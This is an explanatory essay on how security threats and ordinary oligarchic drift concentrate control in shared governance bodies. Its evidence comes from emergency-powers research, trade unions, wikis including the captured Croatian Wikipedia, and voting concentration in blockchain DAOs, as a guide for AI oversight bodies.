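# Security pressure and the concentration of control in shared AI governance

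## What shared control is and how its concentration is measured

Shared AI governance divides authority over advanced AI systems among several parties, such as states, companies, elected councils or the holders of a voting token. Most proposals rely on a shared oversight body, which can make a binding decision only when several independent parties take part. The body may decide who can train a very large model, who can use it, or when its developer has to withdraw it.

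Shared control comes under strain from security pressure, which is any real or claimed threat that somebody uses as a reason to make decisions faster, more secret or more unified. The threat may be a war, a hack, or the theft of a model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which are enough to run a copy of it). *Gatekeeping the Frontier* (2026), from the British defence institute RUSI, describes how US measures that year moved the question of who may use the strongest models out of open politics and into national security.

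### Why divide control, and why not

One argument for dividing control over AI is that nobody holds all of it now. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) traces a cross-border chain from the model through computing power to applications and their deployment, and finds that no organization controls all of it. The paper takes from governance theory the idea of a polycentric order, in which several partly independent centres each have their own means of control and watch one another. Another argument is legitimacy. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, its blueprint for US federal law, calls for representative government to decide how society handles the gravest risks.

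Another concern is what a single holder of control could do. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers what would change if Western countries merged their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. With no rival project, fewer outsiders would have both the skill and the motive to expose malpractice, and nothing would push the project to sell its best systems. A government could write checks and balances into the merged project, but policy is easier to reverse than the pressure on rivals to compete for survival. The benefits of merging also look uncertain. A merger would reduce racing between Western companies but might speed up China's efforts. It would leave fewer security systems to attack but make the remaining target more valuable. Forethought's best guess, heavily hedged,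 is that merging is probably bad on balance.

Alexander Hamilton (1788), in *The Federalist 70*, made the classic case for giving executive power to one person while defending the single president of the proposed US constitution. He wrote that "decision, activity, secrecy, dispatch" come more easily to one person and decline as the number of decision-makers grows. He accepted that quarrels in a legislature often do good by slowing down bad laws, but he saw no such benefit in carrying out a decision, least of all in war. He also argued that sharing power makes it harder to assign blame. In New York, the governor shared the power of appointment with a council, and after a scandalous appointment the governor blamed the council while its members blamed his nomination, so the public could not tell whom to punish.

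Hamilton also doubted that a small council is safer than one person. He argued that six to a dozen members are few enough for an artful leader to unite, and that together they have more influence than any one of them alone. This concern applies to AI oversight, where proposed councils are often about that size. But his argument holds only if the single executive depends on the people and answers to them, and a company founder or the holder of a secret key may do neither. The argument is also about who should carry out the rules, so it still allows many parties to write them.

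*The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a paper on the balance of power in the age of AI, argues that too much distribution of power can set off a race to the bottom, while too much centralization creates a single point of failure when the central authority makes a mistake. Concentrated power is therefore risky even when its holder means well.

There is some statistical evidence on misuse, mostly from states. Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, studied sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found them 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This association may not be causal, because a leader who already wants to weaken the courts has a motive to declare an emergency, and a severe crisis can damage a democracy with or without a declaration. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* classifies 115 of 853 emergency declarations, about one in seven, as unlawful,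 with violations more frequent in autocracies. Violations were also more likely where the constitution required a second chamber to approve the declaration. This requirement may fail to restrain governments, or it may lead to more violations only because it adds another rule they can break.

The remaining objection is that emergency powers, once granted, are never given up. Posner and Vermeule (2003), in *Accommodating Emergencies*, call this the ratchet theory and reject it because its defenders name no mechanism that would let such powers grow but keep them from shrinking. They also reject the theory that strict rules protect people from their own panic, because they found little evidence that laws can control fear. This second argument seems weaker for bodies whose members are in different countries or work for rival firms, since one event may not frighten all of them equally.

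The evidence for a ratchet is mixed. The Brennan Center, a US law institute, keeps a list titled *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*. It includes the emergency over Iran of November 1979 and the one that followed the attacks of September 2001, both of which presidents have renewed ever since, most recently in 2025. It also includes emergencies over Nicaragua, Panama and South Africa that presidents revoked within two to six years, so a permanent ratchet is too strong a claim. One candidate for the missing mechanism is the Act's rule that an emergency lapses after a year unless the president continues it, which leaves the main decision about ending the power to the person who holds it.

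The design of emergency measures may affect whether they endanger democracy. In *Pandemic Backsliding*, Lührmann, Edgell and Maerz (2020) rated governments' responses to Covid-19 and judged that 47 countries had taken emergency measures without putting democracy at risk, while 48 were at high risk. Their criteria included a fixed time limit and a legislature able to force the executive to give up its extra powers. The ratings were forecasts from April 2020, so they show that experts thought restrained emergency government was possible, not how each country fared.

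### Concentration, capture, drift and emergency authority

Control of a shared body is concentrated when a few actors together hold enough formal power to make its decisions, whether or not they use that power together. For example, a council in which three firms hold 60 percent of the votes is concentrated, even if the three have never agreed on anything.

Capture occurs when a narrow group uses a shared body for its own ends. If the three firms vote to pay themselves the council's funds, they have captured the council. Concentrated control makes capture easier but does not prove that it has happened. A small group can also capture a body with dispersed control on a day when most members are absent.

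Oligarchic drift is the gradual passing of control to a small, lasting leadership without any formal change of rules, the pattern behind Robert Michels's "iron law of oligarchy". Because it can happen without a threat, it is the main alternative to security pressure as an explanation whenever control of a body passes to fewer people during a crisis.

Emergency authority is the power to act at once without the ordinary vote. A small group usually holds it, and members may have granted it openly and for good reasons. In *Systematizing DAO Governance*, Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues (2026) explain that such a group responds faster but is also a second centre of power. Much depends on how wide the group's powers are, what triggers them, how long they last, and whether ordinary voters can review its acts or replace it.

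### Voting on a blockchain

Several of the best-documented tests of shared control come from organizations that vote on a blockchain. A blockchain is a record of transactions copied across many computers so that no single operator can secretly rewrite it. Programs stored on it, called smart contracts, can hold money and carry out rules automatically.

A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) is a body that uses programs on a blockchain to manage its rules and funds, usually through votes. Under token voting, each unit of a tradable token counts as one vote, so the system is designed to let people buy influence. Many holders don't have time to follow every proposal, so they assign their votes to a delegate, a person or firm that votes on their behalf. They keep their tokens and can normally take the votes back.

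A quorum is the minimum voting power that must take part for a vote to count. After a vote passes, many DAOs have a timelock, a set waiting period before the program acts. Madhwal and colleagues point out that the wait protects people only if someone notices the danger in time and has the power to stop the action.

Threshold control requires any m of n named people, for example 9 of 12, to approve an action before it can happen. It guards against one dishonest member or one lost key. A fork is a copy of a network or program that part of its community continues under different control. It lets a losing minority leave, though the copy is worth little if users and money stay with the original.

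### Four measures and their blind spots

Suppose five delegates hold 40, 25, 15, 10 and 10 percent of the delegated votes, and the quorum is 35 percent of those votes.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality. It is the average gap between two holders, over all possible pairings (including each holder's zero gap with itself), divided by twice the mean holding. In the example, the average gap is 12 percentage points and the mean holding is 20, so the Gini is 12/40, or 0.30. A value of 0 means all holders have the same amount, and a value close to 1 means one holder among many has nearly everything.

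The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared shares of all holders. Here it is 0.40² + 0.25² + 0.15² + 0.10² + 0.10² = 0.265. It would be 0.25 for four equal holders and 1 for a single holder.

The Nakamoto coefficient is the smallest number of actors who together hold more than half of the voting power. The largest delegate has 40 percent and the two largest together have 65 percent, so the coefficient is 2.

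The effective quorum coalition, a measure from Madhwal and colleagues, is the smallest number of delegates whose combined votes meet the quorum. Here the value is 1, because the largest delegate's 40 exceeds the quorum of 35.

Two small changes to the example, neither of which alters who controls the votes, show how far these numbers can mislead.

| Change to the example | Gini | HHI | Nakamoto coefficient | Effective quorum coalition |
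|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.265 | 2 | 1 |
| 95 accounts with practically no votes join | 0.965 | 0.265 | 2 | 1 |
| The largest delegate spreads its votes evenly over eight accounts | 0.31 | 0.125 | 4 | 2 |

The Gini coefficient has the most serious problem. *SoK: Measuring Blockchain Decentralization* (2025) notes that it covers the whole distribution, including empty accounts. A large number of tiny holders therefore pushes it towards 1. *Are Crypto Ecosystems (De)centralizing?* (2025) points out that a system with only one holder has a Gini of 0, even though it is as centralized as a system can be. *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (2023) found values close to 1 in nearly every DAO it examined, so the measure is of little use for telling them apart.

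Large numbers of tiny accounts barely affect the HHI. *Statistical Confidence in Mining Power Estimates for PoW Blockchains* (2024) shows that an HHI of 0.25 or less rules out a majority holder, because anyone with more than half of the votes alone contributes more than 0.25 to the index. A higher HHI does not imply that one exists, since the example has an HHI of 0.265 and no majority holder. Madhwal and colleagues also warn against borrowing economists' thresholds for the HHI of a market.

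The Nakamoto coefficient is easy to understand but depends on a single cut-off. A body in which two delegates hold 26 and 25 percent and forty-nine others hold 1 percent each also has a coefficient of 2, although it is far less top-heavy than the example. The cut-off also varies between papers. Madhwal and colleagues' formula stops at exactly half, which would change the 4 in the table to a 3.

A delegate who can meet a quorum can still lose the vote. In the example, the other four delegates hold 60 percent and can defeat the largest if they all vote. If the delegates with 25 and 15 percent stay away, the largest wins by 40 to 20. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives a case in which only half of all tokens vote and the smaller holders favour a proposal by two to one. Large holders with 12.6 percent of all tokens can then defeat it.

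All four measures count accounts, and one person may own many. In the last row of the table, this makes the HHI fall by more than half, even though the same delegate still controls 40 percent. Separate owners may also vote together because someone has bribed them or because they follow an influential member whose vote they can see. Fábrega and colleagues therefore propose grouping voters with similar interests into blocs and measuring how power is spread over the blocs. Researchers cannot observe interests directly, so they have to estimate them from evidence such as past votes, but two delegates who always vote alike may simply agree.

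### What to ask after an emergency

To judge whether a threat has undone shared control, one must establish who gained which powers. Vote counts show only part of this. Madhwal and colleagues distinguish between the powers to put proposals on the agenda, vote, carry out decisions and intervene in an emergency. They also consider dependence on outside suppliers of data or infrastructure. Control can remain shared in one of these areas while passing to a single actor in another.

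The next step is to establish whether the threat caused the change or was only the stated reason for it. It helps to know whether power was already concentrated beforehand and whether the new powers fit the danger. Vermeule (2008) observes that executives usually gain authority in emergencies, so some increase proves little. The test is whether they gain more than rational legislators would have given them.

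The last question is whether the holder gave the power back in practice as well as on paper. According to the Brennan Center's list, a US emergency that protected Russian property connected with uranium from nuclear weapons expired in June 2013, but a new emergency declared a year earlier already covered the same property. It also matters who could have forced the holder to return the power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a scenario in which the first AGI project pulls far ahead of everyone else. The project might hand power back, for instance by publishing its models, but that would be its own choice.

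## Unions and wikis: concentration without an outside threat

Oligarchic drift can happen without a threat, so anyone who claims that a threat concentrated power needs a baseline estimate of how much concentration would have happened anyway. Much of the evidence comes from political parties, trade unions and wikis (websites that their users write and edit together). All three face some conflict, since unions fight employers and wikis attract vandals, but their leaders have often entrenched themselves without any emergency.

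### Michels's iron law

The sociologist Robert Michels set out the classic theory in his 1911 book *Political Parties*. His main case was the German Social Democratic Party, the first socialist party in the world with a million members. He was an active member from 1902 to 1907, according to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024). The party was a demanding test of his theory because a party committed to equality is one of the last places one would expect to find a ruling group.

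Michels argues in *Oligarchy*, a set of extracts from his book, that control begins to concentrate because organizations are large. Workers are weak on their own and have to organize, but ten thousand people cannot meet regularly or settle every dispute by discussion, so they appoint delegates. At first they keep these delegates under tight control. Leagues of Italian farm workers required a four-fifths majority to elect a chief, who could not negotiate over wages without written authority signed by every member. Many early English unions filled such posts by rotation or by lot.

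These methods stop working once the job requires knowledge of law, public finance or negotiation. The German party opened a school for its officials in Berlin in 1906. Of the 141 students in 1910–11, 52 already worked for the labour movement, 49 found a post in it straight after the course, and 40 went back to manual work. Expertise makes leaders hard to replace, and Michels considers this the main cause of oligarchy.

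Leaders then gain control of information and procedure. They refer important questions to committees that meet in private. Leaders with experience in parliament know when to propose a motion and how to word it so that a hostile majority votes as they want. Leaders can also force a rebellious colleague to give up an independent journal and publish only in the party's official papers.

Over time, leaders come to treat their posts as their own property and defend them, sometimes by threatening to resign. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in the Italian parliament resigned after a quarrel with party members over the general strike, and voters re-elected all but three. Most members put up with this because they are grateful to their leaders or take little part in the party. Michels describes participation as a pyramid. Enrolled members make up perhaps a tenth or even a thirtieth of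 the party's voters, far fewer attend meetings regularly, and half a dozen people sit on the executive committee. He concludes that organization leads to oligarchy.

This argument does not require an emergency, but the German party had been through one. Michels remarks that many of its leaders had been among its founders and owed some of their prestige to the years when the state enforced laws against socialists. He also wrote a chapter on party life in wartime for the English edition, *Political parties* (1915). His best-known example of control concentrating under ordinary conditions may therefore partly reflect security pressure.

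More seriously, the theory is hard to refute, because Michels can explain away most of the evidence against it. When members act against their leaders' wishes, he blames a misunderstanding in almost every case. The Ruhr miners' strike of 1905 looked spontaneous, but he argues that union leaders had been threatening a strike for months, so the miners believed they had approval. When leaders give way, he considers their submission feigned, or a way to keep younger rivals out. When members remove a leader, he argues that another takes over and the oligarchy survives. He also never says how few people must hold how much power before an organization counts as an oligarchy.

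The weaker claim that control tends to become more concentrated as an organization grows is easier to test. Jacobin calls Michels a flawed theorist but still accepts that professional functionaries tend to dominate large parties.

### The printers' union

In *Union Democracy* (1956), Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman described an apparent exception, the International Typographical Union, a large union of North American printers in which two lasting parties competed for office. Lipset (1988) later wrote that this system showed that the iron law "was not made of iron". The three sociologists surveyed printers in New York and sampled whole workplaces to compare similar men in large and small shops. Their basic sample had only 434 men, but they found large and consistent differences between social settings.

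*Union Democracy Reexamined* (Levi, Olson and colleagues, 2008) lists the conditions that the earlier book credits for the union's democracy. Printers were highly skilled and well educated, and their local branches had considerable autonomy. Members socialized together outside work, which strengthened their commitment to the union. Incomes were fairly equal, and elected officials earned hardly more than the people they represented.

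Some of these conditions bear directly on Michels's argument. An official who loses little income by returning to his trade has less reason to cling to office, and a standing opposition party has experienced people ready to take over. *Union democracy*, AcaWiki's summary of the book, notes that the study mostly compared two variables at a time and so could not estimate how much each condition mattered. It is also unclear how far the explanation applies outside this one union.

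The exception may not have lasted. Levi and colleagues cite a 1989 study by Stratton, who returned to the union nearly thirty years later and concluded that it too had drifted towards oligarchy. They also cite Edelstein and Warner (1976), who found that incumbents rarely lost elections in American and British unions.

Levi and colleagues present the longshore union of the US West Coast as a more durable exception. Its members were not highly educated and it had no lasting opposition parties, so neither condition seems strictly necessary. Like the printers, the dockworkers had fairly equal incomes. They also met daily in a hiring hall where the union shared out the work, and there they talked politics and taught newcomers how the union worked. The union remained democratic even after shipping containers transformed the job and reduced its membership.

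The longshore union's history is also evidence that an outside threat does not always end shared control. The activist A. J. Muste wrote in 1928 that a union has to be an army and a democratic town meeting at the same time. The longshore union took shape during a 1934 strike in which six strikers died and the governor of California sent in the National Guard, yet its members kept control of their leaders. Levi and colleagues chose the union because it was unusual, so we cannot infer from it how often this happens.

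### What happened as 683 wikis grew

Studies of single unions cannot show what usually happens. *Laboratories of Oligarchy?* (Shaw and Hill, 2014) tested the iron law on 683 wikis hosted by Wikia, where volunteers wrote about subjects like video games, television series and food. Administrators can delete pages, lock them against editing and block users. A wiki can have as many administrators as its community likes, at no material cost, so the software gives nobody a reason to keep the group small.

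Shaw and Hill ranked 76,473 wikis by number of contributors, took the top one percent and dropped those with damaged data. They had every edit to the remaining wikis from Wikia's founding in 2004 until April 2010. These wikis had a median of 218 contributors and 7 administrators.

Shaw and Hill tested three predictions about what happens as the number of contributors grows. The first was that the community becomes less likely to appoint new administrators. The second was that existing administrators do more of the editing on the pages where members write rules and settle disputes, for a given total amount of editing on those pages. The third was that administrators undo more of the edits made by experienced contributors, which would suggest that the leaders want something different from the members. To keep spam and vandalism out of this count, they included only people with at least five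 surviving edits and no more than a quarter of their edits undone.

All three predictions held on average. The odds that a wiki would appoint a new administrator in a given week were 19% lower when it had about 2.7 times as many contributors (one unit on the natural logarithm scale), holding its age, activity and existing administrators constant. The same estimate implies odds about 38% lower for a tenfold increase in contributors. The Seattle Wiki, a city guide, appointed no administrators between late 2005 and 2010, although its number of contributors kept growing.

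The other two effects are small. Shaw and Hill write that a 1 percent increase in contributors is associated with 3 percent more rule-page editing by administrators and 5 percent more undone edits, but their coefficients of 0.025 and 0.045 imply increases of about 0.025 and 0.045 percent. The smaller figures fit their remark that the effects on a typical wiki amount to fractions of an edit per week, which members might not experience as a stark shift into oligarchy.

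The results also have more innocent explanations. A community with enough administrators has little reason to appoint more. None of the three measures tracks individual administrators over time, so they do not directly show that the founders kept their posts. However, Shaw and Hill also found that, for a given amount of editing on the rule pages, fewer people took part as wikis grew, counting both administrators and other users. The narrowing therefore involved more than a shortage of official titles. This was an average trend, and some wikis looked much more democratic than others.

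Other research on online communities gives a less uniform picture. Konieczny (2009), in *Governance, Organization, and Democracy on the Internet*, traced how Wikipedia's policy on verifiable sources developed and found many factors that prevented or slowed oligarchy there. This doesn't contradict Shaw and Hill, because one policy on one very large site can differ from the average across hundreds of wikis. *Deconstructing written rules and hierarchy in peer produced software communities* (2022) still described it as unclear whether open-source software projects fall into conventional power structures.

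### How a small group captured the Croatian Wikipedia

From at least 2011 to 2020, a small group of administrators used the Croatian Wikipedia to spread far-right bias and disinformation, and blocked editors who objected. For several years, its article on Jasenovac, a concentration and extermination camp run by Croatian fascists during the Second World War, described it as a "collection and labor camp". The Serbian Wikipedia, which started in the same month of 2003 and uses a closely related language, largely avoided these problems.

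To find out why, Kharazian, Starbird and Hill interviewed fifteen people, including five from the Croatian edition and four from the Serbian one, for *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023). They propose that three conditions together made capture possible. One was the value of the target. Both editions had many readers and a community in which nationalist stories resonated. The target's value may explain why the smaller Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian editions escaped, but it cannot explain the difference between the Croatian and Serbian ones.

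Another condition was how easily newcomers could gain authority. A founder of the Serbian edition recalled that anyone who edited for a month became an administrator, and after two months a "bureaucrat", who can appoint and remove administrators. On the Croatian edition, the founders became less active between 2005 and 2007, and a second generation took over. Its leader was for a time "practically the only active bureaucrat", and people got posts by befriending his circle. Another leading member of the group put allies in charge of investigating abusive accounts, and one of them later fabricated evidence to clear himself.

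The remaining condition was the lack of formal rules. In June 2021 the Croatian page on administrators still had no procedure for removing one. The Serbian edition had rules for appointing and removing administrators, and voters needed an account at least three months old and enough recent edits. This made it harder to rig elections with fake accounts, a tactic the Croatian group often used. The Serbian community also had a local Wikimedia association, a registered non-profit whose existence drew outside attention to how the site was run.

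Serbian Wikipedia's openness could have let in people who wanted to seize the site. Kharazian and colleagues think it was safe because the community combined it with rules that limited what administrators could do. Openness also brought in people who disagreed with each other. One editor estimated that about half were liberals and half were right-wingers, so neither side could easily take control.

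No emergency brought the Croatian group to power, but its members did claim to be protecting against threats when they acted against critics. One administrator, citing a policy against hate speech, blocked an editor for pointing out the site's far-right bias. Another editor recalled how easily the group would declare somebody a bot. An already entrenched leadership can thus invent a threat to justify what it wants to do.

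The comparison has weaknesses. Two former administrators who were said to have played key roles did not reply to the researchers, and most of those who did talk saw capture as a threat. The Serbian edition also had more active editors, which would have helped it resist capture in any case. Capture may also partly explain the missing rules, because administrators who control a site are unlikely to write a procedure for their own removal. With only two main cases, Kharazian and colleagues cannot separate these influences. Still, the problem is not unique to the Croatian edition, since editors of the Azerbaijani Wikipedia have complained of similar abuses.

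Reversing the capture took about a decade. By 2020, volunteers had gotten many of the administrators removed, and Wikipedia had banned the worst offenders. The new leadership had added basic rules on administrators' conduct by July 2022, but a policy on blocking users was still a proposal that October. Throughout the dispute, editors could take complaints to a forum shared by all language editions. Members of a shared body with no authority above it would not have that option.

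### How much concentration to expect

A small leadership is normal in a large voluntary organization. The medians in Shaw and Hill's sample give about one administrator for every thirty contributors, many of whom had probably stopped editing. In unions, incumbents usually win elections. These findings can't be converted into an expected HHI or Nakamoto coefficient because they describe offices and elections rather than shares of the vote. Token-voting organizations need their own baseline because people can buy votes in them from the start.

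The pace of change is more useful for comparison, because ordinary drift seems to take years. A threat is a more plausible cause when power moves within days or weeks, when the body adopts new emergency rules, or when similar bodies that faced no threat did not change. Even then, the threat may only have sped up a process already under way. If nobody recorded who held power before the threat, it is safer to assume that much of the concentration was already there.

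## Who holds the votes in token-governed organizations

Madhwal and colleagues provide a broad and recent baseline for token-voting organizations. They began with all 7,864 organizations on Tally, a website that tracks votes recorded on blockchains. They removed test projects, duplicates, and organizations that had never had a proposal or whose tokens they could not match to a market price. They measured the remaining 54 on 5 October 2026, and for 52 of them they could see how many votes each delegate held.

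A few delegates hold most of these votes. The largest delegate held a median of 42 percent of the delegated votes, and the ten largest together held a median of 98 percent. The median Nakamoto coefficient was 2, but DAOs differed a lot. One had a coefficient of 15, and in another a single delegate held practically every vote.

Quorums often fail to require broad participation. In 24 of the 38 DAOs where Madhwal and colleagues could make the calculation, the largest delegate could meet the quorum alone. In 11 more DAOs outside that group, the quorum was higher than all delegated votes combined, so no vote could count until more holders delegated their tokens.

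Across up to 20 recent proposals per DAO, median turnout was 3.2 percent of registered delegates, and the votes cast came to a median of 4.3 percent of all tokens. Only 25 of the 54 DAOs had finished a vote in the previous year, and the rest were dormant. One delegate could meet the quorum in 14 of the 23 active DAOs with usable data, so dormancy does not explain the weak quorums.

Madhwal and colleagues warn that these numbers measure what large delegates could do. They aren't evidence that the delegates coordinate or that anyone has captured a DAO. The numbers may understate concentration, since they count accounts rather than people. Growth doesn't seem to solve the problem either. DAOs with more valuable tokens had more delegates and more token holders, but their votes were not detectably less concentrated. With only 28 DAOs, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

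A large share of the delegated votes can also be a small share of all tokens. In *Who to regulate?*, a European Central Bank working paper, Born, Gati and colleagues studied four DAOs in 2022 and 2023. Aave and MakerDAO run lending platforms, Uniswap runs an exchange for crypto tokens, and Ampleforth runs a currency that adjusts its own supply. For three of them, the paper reports the votes of the most active voters both as a share of delegated votes and as a share of all tokens.

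| DAO | Share of tokens delegated | Top voters counted | Their share of delegated votes | Their share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ampleforth | 5.0% | 20 | 96.0% | 4.8% |
| MakerDAO | 14.8% | 10 | 66.2% | 9.8% |
| Uniswap | 27.3% | 18 | 52.4% | 14.3% |

Ampleforth's top twenty voters controlled nearly all the delegated votes with less than 5 percent of the tokens. The other holders could in principle outvote them easily. Much of the measured concentration therefore reflects low participation, and it could shrink quickly if more holders took part.

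### How registration, staking and delegation narrow the vote

Some of the concentration comes from rules that DAOs adopted for good reasons. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, examined the code of 48 active DAOs with large treasuries, all on Ethereum, the largest blockchain for financial applications.

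Registration determines which tokens can be used to vote. A DAO usually keeps some tokens in its own treasury and has promised others to staff who have yet to earn them. Neither kind should be used to vote, but all the tokens are identical, so 36 of the 48 DAOs make holders register the wallet (the account) that contains their tokens. The DAO can then keep its own tokens in a program that cannot register. On Uniswap, holders must delegate their votes, to themselves or someone else, before using them, and each delegation costs a transaction fee (Bongaerts, Lambert and colleagues, 2025, *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance*).

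Most holders never register to vote. In the 36 DAOs, an average of 21 percent of outstanding tokens, excluding treasury tokens and those that staff had not yet earned, were registered. Only four DAOs had more than half registered, and two of those register every holder automatically. Identity checks can raise the barrier further. Goldfinch, which requires them before anyone can vote, had less than half a percent of its tokens registered.

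Many of the missing tokens are on exchanges or in lending programs, where their owners earn a return on them. The exchange or program controls the wallet, so the owners cannot register it. In 14 of the 36 DAOs, exchanges and lending programs held more tokens than all registered voters did. Letting exchanges vote with these tokens could give them control over decisions. In 2022 Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, registered to vote on Uniswap. It withdrew after a public outcry and said the registration had been a mistake. Lido, another of the 48 DAOs, does not require voters to register, and Pahari and colleagues write that Binance holds enough Lido tokens to guarantee the outcome of a vote.

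Staking, which requires voters to lock their tokens in a program for a set period, has a clearer security purpose. Without it, an attacker can buy tokens, vote at once and sell them as soon as the vote ends. Pahari and colleagues cite a study of 28 attacks on DAOs in which 10 attackers bought their votes on the open market. With staking, an attacker who ruins the DAO can't sell the locked tokens before they lose value.

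Staking takes two main forms. In six of the DAOs, holders can ask for their tokens back at any time but must wait, typically one or two weeks, and cannot vote with them while they wait. In nine others, holders choose how long to lock their tokens. A longer lock gives them more votes, but they lose votes as the lock nears its end. None of the DAOs with staking had suffered an attack with purchased tokens.

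Long locks had the side effect of moving votes to intermediaries. Curve, Angle and Frax give the most votes, and the largest share of profits, to holders who lock their tokens for four years. Balancer does the same for a one-year lock. Many holders want the profits but also want to be able to sell, and several intermediaries offer them both. A holder permanently hands over the tokens, and the intermediary locks them for the longest possible period, keeps renewing the lock, and keeps the votes. In return, the holder gets a substitute token that pays out the profits minus a fee and can be sold at any time.

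An intermediary called Convex held 53 percent of the votes in Curve and 46 percent in Frax. StakeDAO held 57 percent in Angle, and Aura held 65 percent in Balancer. Three of these four DAOs therefore had a Nakamoto coefficient of 1. The locks, a defence against hostile outsiders, had helped give one organization a majority in each of the three without any emergency. The profit payments probably mattered as much as the locks, since few holders would have had a reason to use an intermediary without the payments. If an intermediary has many owners who decide together how it votes, control is less concentrated than it appears.

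DAOs introduced delegation to raise turnout, which also matters for security. A malicious proposal nearly took money from Indexed Finance's treasury because so few people were voting. A prominent member raised the alarm, and enough voters turned up at the last minute to defeat it. Delegation is meant to make such rescues unnecessary, but it concentrates votes because a wallet can usually name only one delegate.

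Delegation has a smaller measured effect on concentration than staking through intermediaries. Pahari and colleagues compared the share of votes held by the ten largest delegates with the share held by the ten largest direct voters. The delegates' share was more than five percentage points higher in a fifth of the DAOs, and 19.5 points higher in one of them, Gitcoin. The difference was negligible in about 40 percent of the DAOs that allow delegation. The ten largest token holders had more than half of the voting power in 39 of the 48 DAOs, so delegation mostly adds to a concentration that ownership has already produced. Delegated votes were less concentrated than direct votes only in the 0x Protocol, which lets a wallet split its votes among several delegates.

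Two of the DAOs, Illuvium and ParagonsDAO, elect councils instead. Each council has seven members, who serve six-month terms and have one vote each, however many tokens supported them. Voters cannot withdraw their support mid-term. The handover depends on the outgoing members, who have to remove themselves from the shared wallet and add their successors.

Fábrega and colleagues argue that delegation usually makes a DAO less centralized. They count all the holders who never vote as a single bloc, which they call the "inactivity whale". Suppose these holders own 60 percent of the tokens and delegate them equally to six people. That bloc then becomes six blocs of 10 percent, provided the delegates vote independently.

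The disagreement with Pahari and colleagues is mostly about whether to count inactive token holders. An inactive bloc cannot pass a proposal, but its absence reduces the number of votes that others need to win. Delegating its tokens to several independent delegates should therefore make a DAO harder to capture. But if an inactive majority delegates all its tokens to the same popular delegate, that delegate will control a majority of the votes.

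### Who the top voters are and whether they vote together

Born and colleagues searched forums, social media and code-hosting sites to identify the 68 most active voters in their four DAOs, but could not identify 25 of them. Of the rest, 14 were individuals, 13 were crypto companies, 8 were student blockchain societies, 5 were venture capital firms or hedge funds, and 3 had ties to the DAO's own project. In a second sample, which ran to May 2023, 23 of 50 top voters remained unidentified. Outsiders cannot check whom an unidentified delegate works for, or whether two such delegates are the same person.

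Even an identified delegate may be less independent than it seems. Bongaerts and colleagues list seven university groups among the members of a delegate programme run by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invested early in Uniswap.

Messias and Ide (2025), in *Fairness in Token Delegation*, think that the websites where holders choose a delegate make concentration worse. Tally, one of these websites, lets users sort delegates by voting power, by number of supporters or at random, but offers little help in finding someone with similar views. They think delegates who already have many votes attract more because they are easy to find. This is plausible, but they did not test whether a different ranking would change whom people choose.

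To study what voters care about, the researchers linked 391 wallets to posts on DAO forums, used language models to extract the main topics of each person's posts, and grouped people with similar interests. One group, for example, cared mostly about how DAOs manage their treasuries. The paper's abstract states that delegations are frequently out of line with holders' priorities. That is a reasonable suspicion, but the analysis does not report how often holders and their delegates belonged to different groups. People who post on forums are also unusually engaged, so their interests may differ from those of the majority who do not post.

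Their blockchain data are more reliable, and they show how much the concentration of votes differs between DAOs. In the Ethereum Name Service, which provides readable names for wallets, one delegate controlled half of the delegated votes. It took 13 delegates to reach half in Compound, a lending platform, and 16 in Uniswap.

These counts don't show who votes together. Voting-bloc entropy, a measure from Fábrega and colleagues, groups voters into blocs based on past votes and is higher when tokens are divided more evenly among the blocs. Its simplest version, min-entropy, depends only on the largest bloc and equals −log₂ p, where p is that bloc's share of the tokens.

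The five delegates in the earlier example hold 40, 25, 15, 10 and 10 percent of the votes. If they all vote differently, the min-entropy is −log₂ 0.40, or 1.32. If the delegates with 40 and 15 percent always vote alike, they form a bloc of 55 percent, and the min-entropy falls to 0.86. The Nakamoto coefficient stays at 2, even though this bloc can win every vote.

Fábrega and colleagues tested the measure on Uniswap, where proposals go through a preliminary vote before the binding one. Sponsors are supposed to revise their proposals after the first vote to win more support, so the second should show more agreement. Average min-entropy did fall, from 0.78 to 0.66, because people had reached a consensus, which was the purpose of the procedure. The measure's main weakness as evidence of capture is that it also falls in cases like this.

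This weakness matters most in an emergency. Nearly everyone wants to close a security hole, so a vote to close one will look like one large bloc. Fábrega and colleagues suggest giving such proposals less weight or leaving them out. They calculated the measure for 34 DAOs but caution that it does not directly support comparisons between DAOs. It is better suited to following one DAO over time, for instance before and after an attack.

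### When concentration falls or does less harm

Control does not always pass to fewer people over time, contrary to what Michels would have predicted. Bongaerts and colleagues found that the concentration of voting power in Uniswap, measured by the HHI, gradually declined from the start of its governance in September 2020 to April 2022. Concentration remained high, with the largest voter casting an average of 46 percent of the votes and the two largest together casting 65 percent.

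Messias and Ide later found that it took 16 delegates to reach half of Uniswap's votes, which fits a continuing decline in concentration. But they measured votes held, while the earlier figures are for votes cast. Some of the early decline may also have happened because the first owners sold, as they do with any new token. Ownership seems to change more slowly. Born and colleagues found that Uniswap's 100 largest holders had 85 percent of the tokens in both October 2022 and May 2023.

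Concentration may also be less harmful under some conditions. Han, Lee and Li (2026), in *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance*, model a DAO with one large holder and many small ones. The large holder can push through a proposal that brings it a private gain but lowers the platform's value for everybody else. It weighs this gain against the loss in value of its own tokens and the cost of buying enough extra tokens to win. The most dangerous holder has a medium-sized stake, because a holder with a small stake would have to buy too many tokens and one with a very large stake would lose too much on the tokens it already owns.

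The model implies that large holders do less harm on more valuable platforms, where they have more to lose. They should also do less harm when tokens are hard to trade, because buying a majority then costs more, and when they have to lock their tokens for a long time.

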